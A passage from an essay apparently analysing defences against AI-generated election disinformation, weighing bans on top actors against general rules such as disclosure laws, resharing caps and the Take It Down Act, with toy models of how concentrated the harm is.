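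The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company rules helped prevent misuse by campaigns in 2024, but that the norms behind those rules were crumbling. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes how platforms are normalising AI video of public figures, which used to be off-limits. Norden could no longer find the website for the promises that technology companies made in Munich before the 2024 elections.

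Companies also have political reasons to do less. Bernard notes that the right accuses AI developers of bias against conservatives, and that Donald Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg's politically neutral donation to election offices in 2020. These pressures make banning a foreign operator much safer for a company than refusing an American campaign.

### When the biggest spreaders are politicians

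The few people with the most influence may be ones whom nobody can or should ban. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* points out that Trump repeatedly claimed in 2024, without needing AI, that illegal immigrants were entering the country to vote. In a poll that October, more than half of Americans were concerned about noncitizen voting, though the poll can't show how many got the idea from Trump. An expert quoted in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) says that Trump, as president, often shares AI-generated content on Truth Social, which his own company runs.

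In the model, d is then close to zero, and bans won't work however concentrated the harm is. But e may also be low, because a national party can't easily hide from a disclosure law or move its campaign abroad. If the top group causes 80% of the harm, and only a fifth of that harm evades a general rule that halves the harm it covers, the rule removes 42% of the total. High concentration therefore favours actor-level defences that find the top actors when they are covert operators, but when they are parties and candidates, it favours rules that bind everyone, with penalties large enough to matter to an organisation that spends $620,000 on one advert.

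Such rules have to survive legal challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, after the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. Requiring a label is easier to defend in court than banning the content, but a label that fills half the screen can ruin a parody. Limits on how often anyone can reshare political links, like the cap that Grinberg and colleagues simulated, avoid judgements about content, but they also restrict a few people who post a lot without doing harm.

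Partisans who aren't famous, like most of the 2020 supersharers, raise a harder problem, because a platform can ban them quite easily even though they have broken no law. Showing fewer of their offending posts or slowing down resharing is more proportionate than removing their accounts.

### Will targeting look partisan?

Enforcing a neutral rule will almost certainly affect one party more than the other, at least in the United States. Most of the political accounts on DeVerna and colleagues' list were conservative, and Republicans paid for most of the known AI advertising in 2026. If two parties had the same number of accounts on a platform, and 3% of one party's accounts and 1% of the other's broke a neutral rule, perfect enforcement would ban three times as many accounts from the first party.

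Unequal totals are therefore poor evidence of bias, but they don't prove fairness either, because the rule itself could be biased. A list of untrustworthy sites reflects the judgement of whoever compiled it, and a detector may misclassify one side's favourite style of graphic. A better check would be to have reviewers from both parties judge a random sample of decisions, with names and party slogans removed, and compare how often each side's accounts were banned by mistake. X already uses a version of this idea in Community Notes.

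General defences can also treat political sides unequally, or appear to. A disclosure rule burdens Republicans more if they make most of the AI adverts, and a refusal rule can look biased if a model will draw one candidate but not another. The risk of bias is greatest when a government chooses the targets, because it can list its opponents as propagandists. Evidence of hidden control, such as a foreign operator running 300 accounts that pose as Americans, is a safer basis for removal than the content of the posts, because the same test applies whichever side the operator supports.

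### Rare severe harms and sexual deepfakes

In the model, harm is a steady flow, but a single event could do more harm than years of that flow. Suppose ten large operators cause 80 units of harm a year and 1,000 small actors cause 20 between them, so that s is 0.8. If each year one of the small actors also causes a disaster worth 400 units, s falls to 0.16. A defence aimed at the ten operators would then miss 84% of the harm, and nobody could know beforehand which of the 1,000 to watch.

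The fake video about Talarico shows how widely a single item can spread false claims. It was probably AI-generated, falsely accused him of misconduct, and appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. But the case isn't evidence that small actors are the main threat, because the video had links to Russia and so probably came from an organised operator.

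In cases like this, a defender can watch the few places where a fake gets its audience or its credibility. If a new video about voting spreads unusually fast, a platform could briefly hold it back until someone has checked it. A chatbot could decline to repeat an accusation that rests on one anonymous source. Neither measure requires knowing who made the fake, and a handful of companies could adopt both. These measures would sometimes delay true stories, which is a serious drawback in the last week of a campaign.

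Sexual deepfakes of candidates are probably less concentrated in a few actors than covert propaganda is. Anyone with an app and one photograph can make one, and it can humiliate its target or drive them out of politics even if few voters see it. Studies of political content may also miss these images, as Chen and colleagues probably did by leaving out pictures that GPT-4o would not assess.

General defences have a clear advantage here. An image generator can refuse all sexual pictures of real people without deciding what counts as political, and this blocks hardly any satire. For fakes that come from other tools, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The candidate can therefore get a picture taken down without anyone first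 finding out who made it, though banning the worst repeat offenders would still help.
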